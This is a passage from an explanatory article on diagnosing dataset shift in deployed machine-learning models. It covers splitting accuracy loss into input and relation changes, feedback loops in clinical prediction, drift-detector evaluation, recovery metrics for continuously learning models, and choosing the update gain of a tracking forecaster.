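- E_S[*R*_Q − *R*_P], the effect of the changed relation on the shared inputs;
- E_Q[*R*_Q] − E_S[*R*_Q], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the new ones.

In the example, the error on *S* is 20% under the old relation and 25% under the new one. The terms are therefore 5, 5 and 2.5 points, so changed inputs account for 7.5 points and the changed relation for 5. The choice of *S* is somewhat arbitrary, but Cai and colleagues tried other definitions and their conclusions changed little.

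Real data have too many kinds of input to list in a table, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They then give more weight to old examples that look new and to new examples that look old. The method requires recorded outcomes for some of the new data, though fewer than training a new model would.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The changed relation between inputs and employment accounted for 6.3 points of the fall, and the two input terms for 0.8 and 1.4. They had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more of it, so two people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. When they added education and retrained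 on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, so they could fix the changed relation by adding a missing input instead of collecting a new training set from Maryland.

A large term for the changed relation doesn't prove that a model is stale. The error on domestic guests might have doubled because the guests became more erratic. A reference model would then have the same 20% error. Conversely, a model can be stale even when the relation has not changed. Cai and colleagues trained a jobs model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. Unfamiliar inputs accounted for 17.2 points of lost accuracy, and changes in the relation accounted for almost none. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

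In a milder version, young people were overrepresented but the training data covered all ages. Cai and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented people and retrained, which raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The terms don't indicate that remedy very clearly, since the input term that indicates reweighting was 2.0 points and the one that indicates collecting new data was 5.2. Reweighting needs no new data, so it makes sense to try it first.

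The split can also explain why a method for making models robust has failed. DANN, for example, trains a neural network to represent old and new inputs similarly. Cai and colleagues found that an ordinary network lost 7.4 points between old and new satellite images, nearly all of it because the inputs, as the network represented them, had changed. The DANN network lost 7.0 points. Its input terms accounted for only 1.7 of these in total, but the changed relation between represented inputs and labels accounted for 5.3. DANN had made the network represent old and new images more similarly, but images with similar representations no longer had the same labels.

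The method works only where old and new inputs overlap, and only for scores that average over individual examples, which rules out F1.

Later methods address related problems. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) warns against judging whether a relation has changed by swapping models between datasets. If only the inputs have changed, the swapped model has to extrapolate, and its errors look like the effect of a changed relation. The paper measures the change in the data themselves. If *Z* records whether an example is old or new, then

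*I*(*Z*; *X*, *Y*) = *I*(*Z*; *X*) + *I*(*Z*; *Y* | *X*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term on the right is zero if the inputs have the same distribution as before, and the other is zero if the relation is the same. In a comparison of ten measures, only two estimators based on this conditional term separated the two kinds of shift cleanly. They give the size of a change in the data, which may have little to do with its cost in accuracy.

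In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) diagnoses falls in KS, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who repay. When KS falls below a limit, the procedure first tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the fall, then whether a shift in the inputs does, and attributes the rest to the model. That remainder can depend on the order of the steps, as the cancellation example shows, and could also include the effect of errors in the recorded outcomes.

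*TRACE* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much performance on the old data can change when a model trained on shifted data replaces the current one, assuming that only the inputs have shifted. The bound depends partly on how much the two models' outputs differ and how far the inputs have shifted. It is useful to a company that expects the old conditions to return.

### Testing for shifts that have not happened yet

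Existing data can give some idea of how a model would cope with a future shift. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a method in which the user names the variables that may shift, *W*, and those whose distribution must stay the same, *Z*. The method then searches for the part of the test data on which the model does worst, within those limits.

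Suppose that doctors order a certain blood test for 20% of patients of every age, and that a model is wrong about 30% of the patients who get the test and 10% of those who don't. The overall error is 14%. To estimate the error if doctors ordered more tests for the same patients, we can look at the worst 40% of the data, with ages held fixed. This sample contains every tested patient and an equal number of untested ones, so half have had the test and the error is 20%.

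In general, if the sample is a fraction 1 − *α* of the data, the worst-case loss is

*R*_α = max over *h* of E[*h*(*W*, *Z*) *μ*(*W*, *Z*)] / (1 − *α*), subject to E[*h* | *Z*] = 1 − *α*.

Here *μ* is the model's expected loss for given values of *W* and *Z*, and *h* runs from 0 (leave the example out) to 1 (include it). The condition requires the sample to include the same fraction of every kind of patient, so the mix of patients can't change. Without it, the search might pick the age groups on which the model does worst. When Subbaswamy and colleagues allowed all the inputs to vary in a real diagnostic model, the ages in the worst-case sample were quite different from those in the original data.

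They tried the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using emergency-department records from one hospital. Doctors there ordered a certain lab test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst-case sample with a 23% testing rate made up 39% of the first hospital's data. The model's estimated accuracy on that sample was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The result is good for the method, but it is a single comparison, and a real shift could easily have been milder than the worst case.

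In the worst samples, the link between having sepsis and getting the test weakened as the samples got smaller, so the model is likely to do worse in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. Subbaswamy and colleagues judged the model safe across a wide range of testing patterns, partly because its accuracy fell only slightly when the testing rate doubled and partly because it was more accurate than a simple warning score that hospitals already use. Accuracy is a poor basis for that judgement because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis and the method held that share fixed. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate in every sample and would look perfectly stable.

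The method can change how often events occur in the data, but it can't add events the data doesn't contain. Emergency-department records, for example, can't show how a model would perform in intensive care.

### When the model has changed the data

All of these tests assume that current data fairly record what the model is supposed to predict. But people act on predictions, and their actions change the outcomes. Suppose a frozen model correctly gives a patient a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. A reference model trained on treated patients learns a risk of 20%. On current data, the reference model is exact and the frozen model is 20 points too high, so the four-case test classifies the frozen model as stale. Yet 40% is still the correct risk for an untreated patient. If the hospital switches to the reference model and doctors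 stop treating these patients because their predicted risk is low, the risk returns to 40%.

A model can look inaccurate because doctors act on its predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this for patients with sepsis, whose doctors may prevent the predicted drop in blood pressure with fluids and hydrocortisone. If doctors instead withhold a treatment from patients predicted to do badly, those patients will do badly and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out when a model can cause this kind of harm without losing performance, and finds that if a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, that may be a sign that using it has helped.

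Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated how doctors' use of one model affects later models in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. They used data from about 130,000 critical-care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and changed some of the recorded outcomes to what they might have been if doctors had used a model. For instance, if the model correctly predicted a death and the simulated doctors prevented it, the record changed from death to survival.

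In a retraining scenario, Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston data into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, simulated its use in the next, retrained it, and so on. They set each model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm. When doctors prevented just 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted, specificity after one retraining was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model that nobody had used.

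That is the most dramatic figure in the study. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48. These results also assume that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly classed as low-risk died because staff paid them less attention. A few such deaths can lower specificity a lot, since a model has to raise many more alarms to catch them. This may be why preventing 50% of the predicted deaths instead of 5% lowered the average only from 0.48 to 0.41. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does harm even without this neglect.

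In another scenario, Mount Sinai uses one model to prevent kidney injury, which also prevents some deaths, and then trains a second model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. Preventing 5% of the injuries that the first model correctly predicted removed 18 of these deaths from the data, and preventing 50% removed 185. The second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 with 5% prevented and to 0.54 with 50% prevented. Its AUROC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst, so a hospital that tracked AUROC alone would have missed most of the damage.

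In the remaining scenario, the hospital used both models at the same time. When doctors acted on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other model's prediction no longer applied. Of the 23,053 predictions, 259 became invalid when doctors acted on 10% of the correct warnings, and 12,803 when they acted on 75%. The share of kidney-injury predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 45% to 33%. The predictions went out of date within a hospital stay, for reasons unrelated to retraining, and Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new ones after every change in treatment.

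ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the ranges from the published version: a relative loss of 9–39% of specificity after one retraining, 8–15% for the new model, and 1–28% of effective accuracy for two models in use together. These results come from a simulation with assumed rates of intervention, so they show that the problem could be serious but not how large it is in real hospitals. The problem does occur in practice. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that when researchers built a new version of Scotland's score for predicting emergency hospital admissions, family doctors could already see the old version and act on it.

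### Can retraining recover from this?

A model doesn't necessarily get worse each time it is retrained. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is 40%, and doctors lower the real risk by half a point for each point of predicted risk. A prediction of 40% leads to a real risk of 20%. The retrained model predicts 20%, doctors do less, and the risk rises to 30%. With further retraining, the risk moves to 25%, then 27.5%, and settles at about 26.7%, where the prediction matches the outcome. For a patient with an untreated risk of 60%, it settles at 40%. The retrained model underestimates both patients' untreated risk but still ranks them correctly.

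*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) makes a more general argument of this kind. It analyses cases in which outcomes depend linearly on the deployed model's predictions, and concludes that retraining tends to find the factors that don't depend on the model, even when their influence is weaker than the model's own. That is some reason for optimism, but the hospital simulation isn't linear in this way, because doctors there responded to alarms that are either on or off.

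Retraining is less reliable when the model determines which outcomes anyone sees. A bank, for example, finds out whether people repay their loans only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on the accepted cases alone can distort the new model and undermine earlier guarantees that repeated retraining will converge.

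Vaid and colleagues tried either removing patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction or adding an input to mark those patients. Neither method fully restored performance, and both require a record of who acted on which prediction. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid calls on health systems to start keeping this record.

Another remedy is to keep some data free of the model's influence. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses withholding risk scores for a group of patients, who can still get all the same treatments, and retraining the model only on their data. In the blood-pressure example, the retrained model would learn the risk under ordinary care without a score. A hospital could also run the four-case test on this group,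 which would remove the false sign of staleness. A bank would have to go further and lend to some applicants its model rejects.

The patients without scores are at a disadvantage, because their doctors have less information. Choosing them at random gives the least biased data, but Chislett and colleagues point out that asking for consent would probably spoil the randomness, since volunteers differ from other patients. Withholding scores from whole hospitals or regions treats everyone in one place alike, but standards of care then differ between places. Chislett and colleagues think that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable for some dangerous outcomes, even if every patient in it has volunteered.

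## How quickly does a continuously learning model recover after a change?

Some models keep learning after deployment, updating with each new outcome or batch of outcomes. A change in the data still lowers their accuracy, but only until they have learned the new pattern. The accuracy matrix can't measure how long that takes, because each row describes one fixed model and these models change as they make predictions.

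### Predict first, then learn

The usual test is prequential evaluation (short for "predictive sequential"), also known as test-then-train. It repeats a short cycle:

1. A new example arrives without its outcome, and the model makes a prediction.
2. The outcome arrives, and the tester records the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.
3. The model updates itself on the example and its outcome.

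Prequential evaluation tests the model on each example before training on it, so the model is never scored on an example it has already learned from. The main alternative is to train on one block of examples, pause learning, and test on the next block. In *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, Shaker and Hüllermeier prefer the prequential method because a change might occur during a pause, which would bias the measured reaction.

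The tester then has to average the losses, and the choice of average matters a good deal. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, compare three ways of averaging the losses *e*₁ to *e*ᵢ:

- over the whole history, (1/*i*) Σ *e*ₖ;
- over a sliding window, which is the mean of the last *w* losses;
- with a fading factor *α* slightly below 1, Σ *α*ⁱ⁻ᵏ*e*ₖ / Σ *α*ⁱ⁻ᵏ, so that older losses count for less.

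Suppose a model has a 10% error rate over 10,000 predictions, and then a change raises the rate to 40%. After another 1,000 predictions, the average over the whole history has only reached 12.7%. An average over the last 1,000 predictions gives the correct 40%, and one with a fading factor *α* of 0.999 gives 29%. In a long stream, the fading average moves towards each new loss by a fraction 1 − *α* of the gap, so its own gain is 0.001 here. A slow average can make a model that recovers quickly look slow.

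The test procedure can affect results as much as the choice of model. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) lists published accuracies ranging from 66.83% to 80.34% for one standard algorithm, the Hoeffding tree, on the same forest-cover data.

### Updating all the time or only after an alarm

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) distinguishes two adaptation strategies. In passive (or "blind") adaptation, the model updates constantly, whether or not anything has changed. The booking model with a fixed gain does this. In active (or "informed") adaptation, a drift detector monitors the data and triggers a rebuild of all or part of the model when it detects a change.

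Many detectors monitor the model's errors. If the data are stable, a learning model's error rate should fall or level off, so a clear rise suggests that what it learned no longer holds. These detectors need outcomes soon after the predictions, which many applications can't provide. Others compare the distribution of recent inputs with older ones. They can work without outcomes, but they may flag a harmless shift and can't detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and outcomes.

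The Page–Hinkley test is a simple error-based detector. It keeps a running total of how far each value *x*ₜ lies above the mean so far, less a tolerance *δ*:

*m*_T = Σ (*x*ₜ − x̄ₜ − *δ*), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*.

It raises an alarm when *m*_T is more than *λ* above its lowest value so far. With *δ* = 0.1 and *λ* = 100, a jump in the error rate from 10% to 40% adds about 0.2 per prediction, so the alarm comes after roughly 500 predictions. A rise from 10% to 20% does not exceed the tolerance *δ*, so it would never trigger an alarm. Lowering *λ* produces earlier alarms but also more false ones.

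Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues applied this test, with these settings, to artificial streams from four generators, using two learning algorithms. When they gave it the whole-history error, the test detected the change in only one of the eight combinations of generator and algorithm, after an average of 19,698 examples. In that combination, the delay fell to 836 examples with a fading factor of 0.997 and to 1,766 with a factor of 0.9993.

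A model that learns in chunks also has to wait for each chunk to fill. Small chunks let it adapt quickly but take more computing and make it less stable. In *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift*, Kozal, Guzy and Woźniak (2021) shrink the chunks when a detector signals a change, then let them grow back. For example, if chunks normally hold 1,000 examples but restart at 100 and grow by half each time, the model updates six times over the next 2,074 examples instead of twice. The chunks return to full size early if the model's scores stabilize. They found that this method significantly shortened recovery, though it can only help if the detector detects the change.

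### How far accuracy falls and when it comes back

Here is an invented stream of 20 batches, each with 100 predictions. The data change at the start of batch 11. The model could reach 90% accuracy on the old task but can't do better than 80% on the new, harder one.

| Batch | 1–10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 62% | 70% | 77% | 79% | 80% |

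Haug and colleagues propose two measures for a change at a known time *t*_d. **Drift performance deterioration** is the average loss in a window of *W* steps after the change minus the average loss in the *W* steps before it:

DPD = (1/*W*) (Σ *L*(*t*_d + *w*), for *w* = 0 to *W* − 1, − Σ *L*(*t*_d − *w*), for *w* = 1 to *W*).

With *W* = 5 batches, the average error rises by 22.4 points, from 10% to 32.4%. With *W* = 10, the rise is only 16.2 points, because the window includes more batches from after the recovery. In both cases, ten of the points are not due to slow learning, since the error would rise from 10% to 20% even if the model adapted instantly.

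**Drift restoration time** is the time until the loss is back to its average before the change:

DRT = *t*_res − *t*_d, where *t*_res = min{*t* ≥ *t*_d : *L*(*t*) ≤ average loss over the *W* steps before *t*_d}.

The formula is flawed because it compares an average from before the change with the loss at a single step after it. If each step is one prediction, a correct answer has a loss of 0, which is below the earlier average of 0.1, so the first correct answer counts as recovery. In batch 11 the model is right half the time, so there is a 50% chance that its first prediction is correct and the restoration time is zero. Haug and colleagues describe the measure in words as the time until average performance returns, and comparing two averages would come closer to that. Scoring whole batches also makes a lucky result less likely.

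But scoring by batch exposes the other fault. In the example, the error never returns to 10%, so the measure never records a recovery, even though the model is doing as well as it can by batch 16. If the new task were easier than the old one, the measure would record a recovery too early.

### Comparing with streams that never change

Shaker and Hüllermeier avoid this by running the same learning algorithm on three streams. Stream A contains only the old task and stream B only the new one. Stream C starts as A and turns into B. At time *t*, its next example comes from A with probability

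*λ*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(4(*t* − *t*₀)/*w*)),

and otherwise from B. The midpoint of the change is *t*₀, and *w* controls how long it takes: the share of old examples falls from 88% to 12% over a period of length *w*. For instance, A could be a task of rating red wines and B one of rating white wines.

The models trained on A and B are the references. Let *t*₁ be the time when accuracy on C drops below 95% of accuracy on A, and *t*₂ the time when it recovers to 95% of accuracy on B. Shaker and Hüllermeier define the "duration" of recovery as (*t*₂ − *t*₁)/*T*, where *T* is the length of the stream. Kozal and colleagues call the interval between the two times the **restoration time**.

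In the example, accuracy is a steady 90% on A and a steady 80% on B, so the thresholds are 85.5% and 76%. Accuracy falls below 85.5% in batch 11 and rises above 76% in batch 14. Restoration therefore takes three batches, and the duration is 3/20 = 0.15. The recovery now has an end point because its threshold is based on accuracy on B, the new task.

The **maximum performance loss** compares accuracy on C with *S*(*t*), the lower of the accuracies on A and B at the same moment:

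max over *t* of (*S*(*t*) − *S*_C(*t*)) / *S*(*t*).

Here *S* is 80%, and the worst batch gives (80 − 50)/80 = 37.5%. An instantly adapting model would score zero.

The duration has its own weakness because it depends on the length of the stream. If the example had lasted 40 batches, the same recovery would have scored 0.075. The number of batches is easier to interpret. A single run could also cross the threshold by luck, so Shaker and Hüllermeier recommend repeating the experiment with the examples in different random orders and averaging the curves.

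Some loss of accuracy during a gradual change may be unavoidable, and the reference streams help to estimate how much. Halfway through the change, each example is equally likely to come from either task. The old model is right on 90% of the old examples and, at worst, none of the new ones, so its overall accuracy is at least 45%. By the same reasoning, the new model's is at least 40%. The best possible model would therefore be at least 45% accurate, and an algorithm that falls below that is doing worse than it needs to.

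Shaker and Hüllermeier mostly made stream B by changing the labels of a real dataset. In one test, they swapped the labels "edible" and "poisonous" for 8,124 mushrooms. The accuracy of an adaptive decision tree and of IBLStreams, a method that stores past examples and predicts from them, dropped steeply and then recovered well. On 683 breast-cancer cases with swapped labels, only IBLStreams recovered, although its accuracy first fell below the estimated bound. Shaker and Hüllermeier suggest that deleting outdated examples is easier than rebuilding a tree, and that the cancer stream was too short for the trees to finish recovering.

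Recovery also depended on the direction of the change. The FLEXFIS algorithm recovered when an artificial task became easier, but not when it became harder. Swapping every label is an extreme change, so these results are better for comparing algorithms than for predicting how many weeks a deployed model will need to recover. The travel company couldn't run stream B in advance either, because it would need data from after the change.

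### How good is the detector?

A model that adapts only after an alarm can't begin to recover until the detector registers the change. Suppose a stream changes at examples 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000, and a detector raises alarms at 1,000, 2,100, 3,500, 5,300 and 6,000. The tester counts an alarm as correct if it comes within 500 examples after a change.

- The **detection delay** is the time from a change to the first correct alarm. The delays are 100 and 300, with a mean of 200.
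- The **missed-detection rate** is the share of changes with no correct alarm, here 1/3.
- The **mean time between false alarms** is 2,500, because the false alarms are at 1,000, 3,500 and 6,000.

The **mean time ratio** combines them:

MTR = (mean time between false alarms / mean delay) × (1 − missed-detection rate).

For this detector it is (2,500/200) × 2/3 = 8.3, and higher is better.

Reporting only one of the first three measures makes little sense, because a detector can score perfectly on missed changes and delay by raising an alarm at every step, or on false alarms by never raising one. The mean time ratio combines the three, but Haug and colleagues warn that its values can vary greatly between datasets. It is also undefined for a perfect detector, because calculating a mean time between false alarms requires at least two of them.

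The scores also depend on how long after a change an alarm still counts as correct. If the tester allows only 200 examples, the alarm at 5,300 counts as false and the change at 5,000 as missed, so the mean delay improves from 200 to 100 although the detector is the same. Komorniczak's comparison includes two measures that need no such window: the average distance from each alarm to the nearest change, which is 780 here, and the average distance from each change to the nearest alarm, which is 800.

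### Why accuracy is a poor judge of detectors

Researchers often skip these measures. They rebuild a model every time the detector raises an alarm, and treat the model's accuracy as the detector's score. Bifet (2017), in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, showed that a method that detects nothing can do well on this test. According to Komorniczak, rebuilding the model each time a fixed number of examples had arrived gave better accuracy than any detector in the study.

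Bifet attributes this to temporal dependence, meaning that outcomes close together in time tend to be alike. *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) shows how strong the effect can be with a baseline that ignores all the inputs and repeats the last label. If the last outcome was "up", it predicts "up" again.

The Electricity dataset is a popular test for adaptive models. The task is to predict, every half hour, whether the price of electricity in New South Wales is above or below its average over the last 24 hours. Repeating the last label is right 85.3% of the time, since the label changes only about once in seven observations. Only six of 18 published results for adaptive models on this dataset were better.

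The baseline can look very adaptive. Whenever the outcome switches, it makes one mistake and is right again from the next observation until the next switch. But it has learned nothing about how demand, the time of day or anything else affects the price. To remove this advantage, Žliobaitė and colleagues propose the Kappa-Temporal statistic,

*κ*_per = (*p* − *p*_per) / (1 − *p*_per),

where *p* is the model's accuracy and *p*_per the baseline's. One published model with an accuracy of 84.8% gets −0.03, and another with 88.5% gets 0.22. If one outcome is much more common than the others, the tester should also compare the model with always predicting that outcome.

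False alarms can bring a model closer to the last-label baseline. After each rebuild the model has only a few recent examples to learn from, and when outcomes come in runs, most of those examples have the same label as the next one. Žliobaitė and colleagues tested this by replacing a detector with one that fired at random. They used three versions of the Electricity data and of a forest-cover dataset:

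| Version | Real changes | Runs of the same label | Effect of more random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | Yes | Yes | Accuracy rises |
| Examples shuffled within each class | No | Yes | Accuracy rises |
| Everything shuffled | No | No | Accuracy falls |

The middle row is the most convincing evidence. There was no drift to detect, so every alarm was false, and accuracy still went up.

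Temporal dependence doesn't account for every gain, though. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) compared methods on 11 real or partly real streams. One stream involves identifying flying insects from sensor readings under conditions that change abruptly. Repeating the last label was right only 25.0% of the time. Naive Bayes, a simple model, scored 53.6% by itself and 63.2% when a detector called ADWIN could reset it. The resets clearly helped here, although that doesn't prove they came at the right times. They also found that ordinary batch-learning methods often did better than methods with detectors, so the choice of model can matter more than whether it has a detector.

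A more basic objection is that whether a detector raises an alarm depends on how it divides up the data. Suppose an average rises steadily from 0 to 10. A detector that compares the first half of the period with the second gets averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, a difference of only 5. Other dividing points give different averages, and usually nobody knows which point is right.

A user who only wants accurate predictions may not need correct alarms. Rebuilding the model on a fixed schedule may be enough if it is cheap. Correct alarms matter when each rebuild requires expensive labels or computing, or when the user wants to know that something has changed.

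### Random alarms in synthetic streams

Komorniczak used an artificial detector that fires at random to study how accuracy relates to detection quality. In her main experiment, she generated 500 streams with 3 to 25 sudden changes each. The model learned from one chunk of 200 examples, then stayed frozen until an alarm triggered a rebuild. She correlated accuracy with eight measures of detection quality, including all those described above.

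Accuracy correlated most strongly with the missed-detection rate. This correlation was negative, as one would hope, meaning that models were more accurate when the detector missed fewer changes. The correlations with the other measures were weaker and positive. For both average distances, this is the opposite of what one would hope, because accuracy was higher when alarms were further from the changes. The pattern was the same for all five types of model she tried.

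Komorniczak reports that accuracy rose with both the mean time between false alarms and the false-alarm rate. These results are hard to reconcile because she defines the rate as the inverse of that time, which reverses the ranking, so the two rank correlations should have opposite signs. The results for missed changes and distances don't depend on this inconsistency, and they are enough to show that accuracy mostly reflects one aspect of detection.

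The correlations also depended on the stream generator. Komorniczak repeated the experiment with seven generators, and the correlations were clear in four and weak in three. In two of the weak cases, Sine and AGRAWAL, the changes barely affected accuracy, so accuracy was almost useless for judging the detector. The correlation between longer delays and higher accuracy was stronger for gradual and incremental changes than for sudden ones. Several alarms during one slow change can help the model keep up, even though they worsen the detector's own scores.

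Her detector fired about as often as the data changed, so the experiments don't cover detectors that fire constantly or almost never, where the choice of measure might matter most.

### Few real streams come with dates

Most of these measures require knowing when the data changed. This is rarely known for real streams, so most of the research uses artificial ones. A compromise is to cause a change in real data. For the insect dataset, for example, researchers altered the temperature and humidity around the insects.

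Sometimes a historical event gives the date of a change. In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) use the Electricity data because on 2 May 1997 new rules allowed wholesale trading between New South Wales and neighbouring markets. Three inputs that had been constant then began to vary. They also use flight records in which the pattern of delays changes at weekends. They don't retrain the model after an alarm, so retraining that happens to help doesn't count in the detector's favour.

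Even when the date of one change is known, the data may contain others. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues begin testing on the Electricity data in mid-April 1997 and count any alarm before the week of 2 May as false. If electricity use had shifted in late April for an unrecorded reason, their scoring would count a correct detection as a false alarm.

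## How much resistance to new data is right?

For the simplest kind of tracking model, a formula gives the best balance between following real changes and ignoring flukes.

### The best gain

The simplest tracking model is the rule that updated the booking share earlier:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (observation − old estimate),

where *K* is the gain. If the true value jumps and then stays put, each observation closes a fraction *K* of the gap, so (1 − *K*)ⁿ of it remains after *n* observations. The half-life, which is the number of observations needed to close half the gap, is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *K*). It is one observation for a gain of 0.5 and about 6.6 for a gain of 0.1.

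That calculation leaves out noise. Suppose the true share of bookings in hand at 30 days drifts from one date to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and individual dates scatter around the true share with a standard deviation of 5 points. The ratio of the drift variance to the noise variance, *q*, is then 0.5²/5² = 0.01.

Now count variance in units of the noise variance, and let *V* be the variance of the model's error just before a new observation arrives. The observation itself has a variance of 1. The best way to combine two uncertain values is to weight each by how precise it is, which gives the observation a weight of

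*K* = *V*/(*V* + 1).

Combining them reduces the variance to *V*/(*V* + 1). The true share then wanders again, which adds *q*. In the long run the reduction and the addition balance, so *V* = *V*/(*V* + 1) + *q*, and therefore

*V* = (*q* + √(*q*² + 4*q*))/2.

With *q* = 0.01, *V* is 0.105 and the best gain is 0.095. At that gain, the estimate takes about seven observations to cover half of any jump in the true share. With *q* = 1, where the drift is as large as the noise, the best gain is 0.62. If the true share never changes, the best gain shrinks towards zero as data build up, because the best estimate is then the average of all observations.

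The cost of other gains in the booking example is as follows:

| Gain | Half-life | Typical error in the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 dates | 2.6 points |
| 0.05 | 14 dates | 1.8 points |
| 0.095 | 7 dates | 1.6 points |
| 0.2 | 3 dates | 1.9 points |
| 0.5 | 1 date | 2.9 points |

The model with a gain of 0.5 recovers from a jump seven times as fast as the best one, but its typical error is almost twice as large. A slow model is therefore too rigid only if its gain is below the best gain for its data. The gain doesn't have to be exact, since halving or doubling the best gain adds only about 10–15% to the typical error.

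The formula assumes that drift is steady. If the share stays still for years and then jumps, a model does better with a low gain in quiet periods and a high one after a jump than with any constant gain. The formula also assumes that updating is free. Barilla (2025) shows in *When and what to learn in a changing world* that with a fixed cost per update, the best policy eventually either gathers information at regular intervals or stops gathering it.

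Researchers can compare a forecaster's actual gain with the best possible gain. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes how to repeat a 2011 experiment of this kind with language models in place of human managers. Each model forecasts demand for 50 rounds. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 in both conditions. The level of demand stays constant in the stable condition and moves with a standard deviation of 40 per round in the unstable one. The hypothesis is that forecasters overreact in the stable condition and underreact in the unstable one.

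These conditions make the hypothesis easy to confirm. The best gain is close to 0 in the stable condition and 0.94 in the unstable one, where *q* is 16. A forecaster who used a gain of 0.5 in both would fit the hypothesis exactly. This would show that the forecaster doesn't adjust to the setting, which is a different fault from generally reacting too much or too little.

### Detecting rigidity from forecasts alone

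Usually nobody knows *q*, but a model's errors are evidence of whether its gain is too low or too high. Suppose the true share drops from 50% to 40% and the model has a gain of 0.1. Its next errors are −10 points, −9, −8.1 and so on, all with the same sign. Tracking signals, a common monitoring tool, raise an alarm when they detect this pattern. A model that is too reactive tends to make errors that alternate in sign, because it moves towards a fluke and the next observation is back to normal. At the best gain, an error doesn't help predict the next one.

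The error-on-revision test puts a number on this. It fits a straight line to pairs of values from the model's record:

next error = *a* + *b* × last revision.

An error is the outcome minus the forecast, and a revision is the change in the forecast. For the tracking model, each revision is *K* times the error before it, so

*b* = (correlation between successive errors) / *K*.

The coefficient *b* is zero at the best gain, positive if the model is too rigid and negative if it is too reactive. In the booking example:

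| Gain | Correlation between successive errors | *b* | Forecasts needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 9.4 | about 110 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.3 | about 1,000 |
| 0.095 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.4 | about 660 |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | −0.5 | about 70 |

The last column shows roughly how many forecasts are needed for the correlation to reach twice its standard error. The test detects a badly set gain fairly quickly but needs a long record to detect a mildly wrong one. The longer wait matters less because a mildly wrong gain reduces accuracy only slightly.

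The sign of *b* gives the direction of the correction, but its size is not a reliable guide to the amount. A value of −0.5 suggests making each revision half as large, but halving a gain of 0.5 gives 0.25, which is still well above the best gain of 0.095. The user therefore has to run the test again after making the correction. Errors can also keep the same sign for another reason, such as a steady trend that the model can't represent. The test doesn't work on a frozen model, because it makes no revisions, but the correlation between successive errors is still available.

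### Where the test comes from

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced the test to find out how quickly economic forecasters absorb news. They applied it to the average forecast of a group. In one of their models, each forecaster sees the true state of the economy through some private noise and updates with the best gain *K* for that noise. Averaging over many forecasters cancels the noise, and the average forecast then follows

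error = ((1 − *K*)/*K*) × revision + an unpredictable part.

This is the same as the noise-free jump in the booking share. With a gain of 0.1, the first revision is −1 point and the next error is −9 points, so the ratio of error to revision is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

For forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko's 2010 working paper reports a coefficient of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. This implies a gain of 1/(1 + 1.23) = 0.45, so forecasters gave new information less than half the weight they would have given it if it had been free of noise. The same coefficient would also result if forecasters updated perfectly but only every six to seven months on average. The published article reports a similar coefficient of 1.2 for inflation and an average of about 0.7 across 13 economic variables.

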